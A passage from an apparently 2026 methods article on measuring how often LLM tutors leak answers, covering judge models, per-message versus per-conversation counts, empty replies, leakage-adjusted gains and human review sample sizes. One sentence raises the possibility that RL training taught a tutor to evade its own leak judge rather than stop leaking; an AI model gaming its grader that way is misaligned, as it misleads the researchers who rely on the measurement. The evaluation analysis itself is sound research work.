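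The judge model may matter too. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a benchmark of small language models as programming tutors, reports that small models were severely lenient judges. The benchmark switched to Claude Sonnet 4, with instructions that went through four versions. With the final version, the judge's overall scores came within 7 percentage points of human scores for three tutor models, but the gap was larger for a fourth, so a judge's accuracy can vary by tutor. Those scores cover tutoring in general, so they don't show whether Gemma3-27B missed leaks.

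The way researchers prompt the simulated student may also affect a reported leakage rate. Zhao, Knežević and Käser (2026) warn in *Evaluating Answer Leakage Robustness of LLM Tutors against Adversarial Student Attacks* that differences in these prompts can change a tutor's replies enough to limit comparisons between studies.

It is also unclear which training run of TutorRL-7B Macina and colleagues tested. eth-nlped doesn't give λ on the card for this model or for *TutorRL-7B-think*, a variant that reasons privately before it replies, and the TutorRL paper doesn't identify which run became the published model. TutorRL-7B's card describes a tutor that withholds final solutions, so a run with λ at zero would be an odd choice, but any of the penalised runs without private reasoning would fit. An assessor who needs the value has to ask the researchers. Without it, the 83% can't be attributed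 to λ = 0.75 or any other setting.

The fairest comparison is between the trained and untrained tutors in the same test. In the EDUARDO paper, leakage was 92.9% for the untrained model (95% interval 90.7% to 95.1%) and 82.8% for TutorRL-7B (79.4% to 86.0%). Training seems to have reduced leakage, but only by about a tenth. In the original test, training with λ = 0.75 reduced it by nearly two-thirds.

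The smaller reduction could mean that TutorRL mostly trained the tutor to avoid what its own judge checked for. It could also mean that EDUARDO's pass-or-fail rule is too coarse to detect when a tutor improves from announcing answers to naming the method too soon.

An assessor can separate some of these causes without generating new conversations by having both judge models apply both rules to the same saved ones. If the rate changes mainly with the rule, the dispute is about what counts as a leak. If it changes mainly with the judge, people need to label some of the conversations to show which judge is right. If neither explains the gap, the assessor has to generate new conversations, changing the tutor's prompt, the student's prompt or the length limit one at a time.

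### Counting messages or conversations

*SocraticRepair* shows how much the unit of counting matters. Kopytskyi, Seyedebrahimi and Yang (2026) trained a 7B model on example dialogues, without reinforcement learning, to help students find bugs in Python programs. To compare it with GPT-4o, they ran 159 simulated conversations with each tutor and counted every message that revealed the solution too early.

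| | SocraticRepair | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Messages with a leak | 24 of 1,276 (1.88%) | 59 of 794 (7.43%) |
| Conversations with a leak | 20 of 159 (12.6%) | 53 of 159 (33.3%) |
| Average rounds per conversation | 8.04 | 4.99 |

GPT-4o leaked four times as often as SocraticRepair per message but only 2.6 times as often per conversation. SocraticRepair's conversations were longer, so each one gave it more chances to leak, while the extra messages without leaks lowered its rate per message. If GPT-4o had leaked the same 59 times but sent 1,276 messages, its rate per message would have fallen from 7.4% to 4.6%, even though no fewer students would have seen a leak.

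SocraticRepair's 24 leaks were also spread across 20 conversations, and GPT-4o's 59 across 53. One leak is usually enough to spoil an exercise, so the rate per conversation is more useful to a teacher. The rate per message helps show when a tutor tends to reveal answers.

The difference between the two tutors is probably real. Treating all the conversations as independent gives a standard error of about 4.6 points for the 20.8-point gap. But the conversations came from only 53 programming cases, each with three versions of the student, and a case that leads the tutor to leak in one conversation may do so in all three. At worst, the three conversations about each case would always turn out alike. The standard error would then be about 7.9 points, and the gap would still be 2.6 times as large.

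Researchers can avoid these problems by publishing the counts along with the percentages.

### Looking for silence

EDUARDO's untrained 4B model leaked answers in 17% of conversations, and after training it leaked them in 31%. The rise may not mean that training made the model worse, because 70% of the untrained model's messages were empty and an empty message can't leak an answer.

The untrained model sent an average of 4.4 messages per conversation, but only about 1.3 of them contained text. The trained model sent about 7.9 with text. If each model's messages with text were all equally likely to leak the answer, the untrained model leaked in about 13% of them and the trained model in about 4.5%. At its 13% rate, the untrained model would have leaked the answer in about two-thirds of its conversations if it had sent as many messages with text as the trained model. These estimates are rough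 because early messages may be riskier than later ones and the empty messages probably cluster on hard problems. But the apparent increase in leakage per conversation could easily hide a large reduction per message.

Macina and colleagues handle this fairly well. They publish the share of empty messages for their own models and the untrained ones, and mark a result as unreliable if more than 15% of messages were empty or more than 15% of conversations ran out of space. The 15% cut-off is arbitrary, though. Their trained 14B tutor is not marked as unreliable, but 10.7% of its messages were empty and 11.1% of its conversations ended early, so its leakage rate of 32% may be somewhat too low.

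A tutor's silence mostly lowers its measured leakage rate, so a high rate can still be credible. The untrained 14B model leaked in 98% of conversations even though it ran out of space in 26% of them, so its true rate is unlikely to be much lower.

Unfinished conversations can have a similar effect if researchers leave them in the total. Eleven of SocraticRepair's 159 conversations didn't finish. If all 20 leaking conversations were among the 148 that did, the rate would be 13.5% instead of 12.6%. That difference is small, but it could be large with hundreds of unfinished conversations. An assessor should also check what the program does when the judge's reply is unreadable, since counting it as a pass would hide leaks.

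An assessor can't identify a tutor that only ever replies "Keep going!" from the share of empty messages, so they also have to check how much the students improved.

### Comparing success with and without a leak

A student's overall gain can't show whether the tutor leaked. TutorRL-7B and its untrained base leaked in 83% and 93% of conversations, yet they produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14 in EDUARDO's test on new problems, with the tutor's words hidden. Training cut the 14B tutor's leakage by two-thirds but barely changed the gain.

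A student model can improve without a teacher. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026), Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues gave student models up to ten attempts at each problem. On olympiad mathematics, accuracy rose by 20.7 points when the students saw only their own earlier attempts, and by 36.9 points when they had feedback from the best available teacher model. More than half of the improvement was therefore possible without teaching. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, so retrying helps more than it would in a single post-test. Even so, the result is a good reason to include a control tutor that only writes "go on".

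The next step is to compare the gain in conversations that leaked with the gain in those that didn't. This idea comes from research on how language models explain their own answers. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) asked whether an explanation helps an observer, itself a language model, predict another model's answer. An explanation can make prediction easy by simply stating the answer, so they needed a way to account for that.

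They classed an explanation as leaking if the observer could predict the answer from the explanation alone, without seeing the question. They then measured how much the explanation improved the observer's accuracy over seeing only the question. They did this separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaged the two results:

LAS = (average improvement with a leak + average improvement without a leak) ÷ 2

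Each group counts for half, however many explanations it contains, so a model can't raise its score just by leaking more often.

The adjustment changed the ranking on a set of common-sense questions. The observer predicted the answer 92.3% of the time with one model's explanations and 90.1% of the time with explanations written by people. After the adjustment, the human explanations scored 14.7 points and the model's scored −1.3.

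The same calculation works for tutors. In this invented example, each tutor holds 100 conversations, and the gains are in percentage points.

| | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a leak | 80 | 20 |
| Gain with a leak | 40 | 40 |
| Gain without a leak | 5 | 25 |
| Ordinary average gain | 33 | 28 |
| Leakage-adjusted gain | 22.5 | 32.5 |

Tutor A looks better on the ordinary average because most of its students could copy an answer. It hardly helps when it doesn't leak, whereas Tutor B has a smaller average gain but helps much more when students have to do the work.

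For a tutor, the gain without a leak is more informative than the adjusted average. Hase and colleagues gave leaking explanations half the weight because they didn't regard a leak as a fault in itself. By their measure, human explanations leaked 85% of the time on one dataset and 97% on another. A tutor's designer does regard leaks as a fault, so they have little reason to give credit for the 40 points.

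Comparing leaked and unleaked conversations can mislead if the tutor leaks mainly on certain problems. It may give the answer away on hard problems and guide the student on easy ones, so the two groups would differ in difficulty as well as leakage. Subtracting the student's unaided solve rate removes part of this difference. Holding several conversations about each problem is better, because an assessor can then compare leaked and unleaked conversations about the same problem.

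Missed leaks are harder to deal with because they end up in the group that supposedly has none. Hase and colleagues checked 600 explanations by taking the observer's role themselves. Their model had classed 214 of the explanations as non-leaking, but the researchers could guess the answer from 87 of those 214. If a leak judge for tutors misses near-answer hints at a similar rate, the gain without a leak will look much larger than it is.

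A simpler version of the check measures the share of helpful hints that contained the correct answer. *Simulating Student-Tutor Interactions with LLMs for Multilingual Math Feedback* (2025) reports a share close to zero for most languages, which is good evidence that students in those languages weren't copying a stated answer. But the program searched only for the exact number, so it would have missed hints that came close to stating the answer.

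### How many transcripts people should read

All of these checks depend on a judge's verdicts, so people have to read some of the conversations themselves. If a tutor leaks in 5% of conversations, the chance of finding no leak in n randomly chosen ones is 0.95 to the power n. That chance is 36% with 20 conversations and drops below 5% at 59. Measuring the leakage rate takes many more conversations than finding one leak.

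| Purpose, if the true rate is 5% | Conversations to read |
|---|---|
| Have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak | 59 |
| Have a 99% chance of seeing at least one leak | 90 |
| Estimate the rate to within about 3 points | about 200 |
| Estimate the rate to within about 2 points | about 460 |
| Have an 80% chance of telling it from a tutor that leaks in 10% | about 430 for each tutor |

These figures hold only if readers notice every leak. If they notice only four in five, they need 74 conversations instead of 59 for a 95% chance of finding one. The conversations should also cover different problems, because ten conversations about one problem may all go wrong in the same way.

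Reading only the conversations that the judge rejected can reveal false alarms but not missed leaks. Suppose a judge rejects 25 of 500 conversations, for a reported rate of 5%. People read all 25 and agree that 20 contain a leak. They then read 100 of the 475 that the judge passed and find leaks in 6. That suggests about 28 missed leaks among the 475, which together with the 20 confirmed leaks would make the true rate about 10%. With only six leaks in the sample, a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 16% is plausible.

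Even if someone reads 59 of the passed conversations and finds no leaks, the judge could still have missed leaks in up to about 5% of all the conversations it passed, which would make the true leakage rate double the reported one.

The human check in the SocraticRepair paper is much smaller. A third-year computer science student scored 40 randomly chosen messages, and their agreement with the judge on disclosure had a Cohen's kappa of 0.83. At the rates Kopytskyi and colleagues report, 40 messages would usually contain between one and three leaks, but a kappa of 0.83 requires about seven leaks and two disagreements. The sample may have contained unusually many leaks, or the researchers may have selected it in a way they don't describe. In either case, the kappa depends on a few messages, and one more disagreement would have lowered it noticeably.

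Readers should have the correct answer in front of them but not see the judge's verdict. At least two people should label some of the same conversations, since the calculator dialogue shows that even researchers can miss a leak. When they disagree, their reasons may reveal a gap in the rule.

### What a paper should report

- The full leak rule, the judge model, what the judge could see, and how the researchers combined its verdicts.
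- The tutor's and student's prompts, the message limit, the penalty weight and the exact model tested.
- The untrained model's leakage rate under the same conditions, and results from repeated training runs.
- The number of leaking messages and leaking conversations, with the totals for both.
- The share of empty messages, unfinished conversations and unreadable verdicts, and how the researchers counted them.
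- The student's gain with a leak, without a leak, and with the same number of turns but no help.
- How many conversations people read, how the researchers chose them, and how many leaks people found among those that the judge had passed.
- The conversations themselves, so that another team can judge them again under a different rule.
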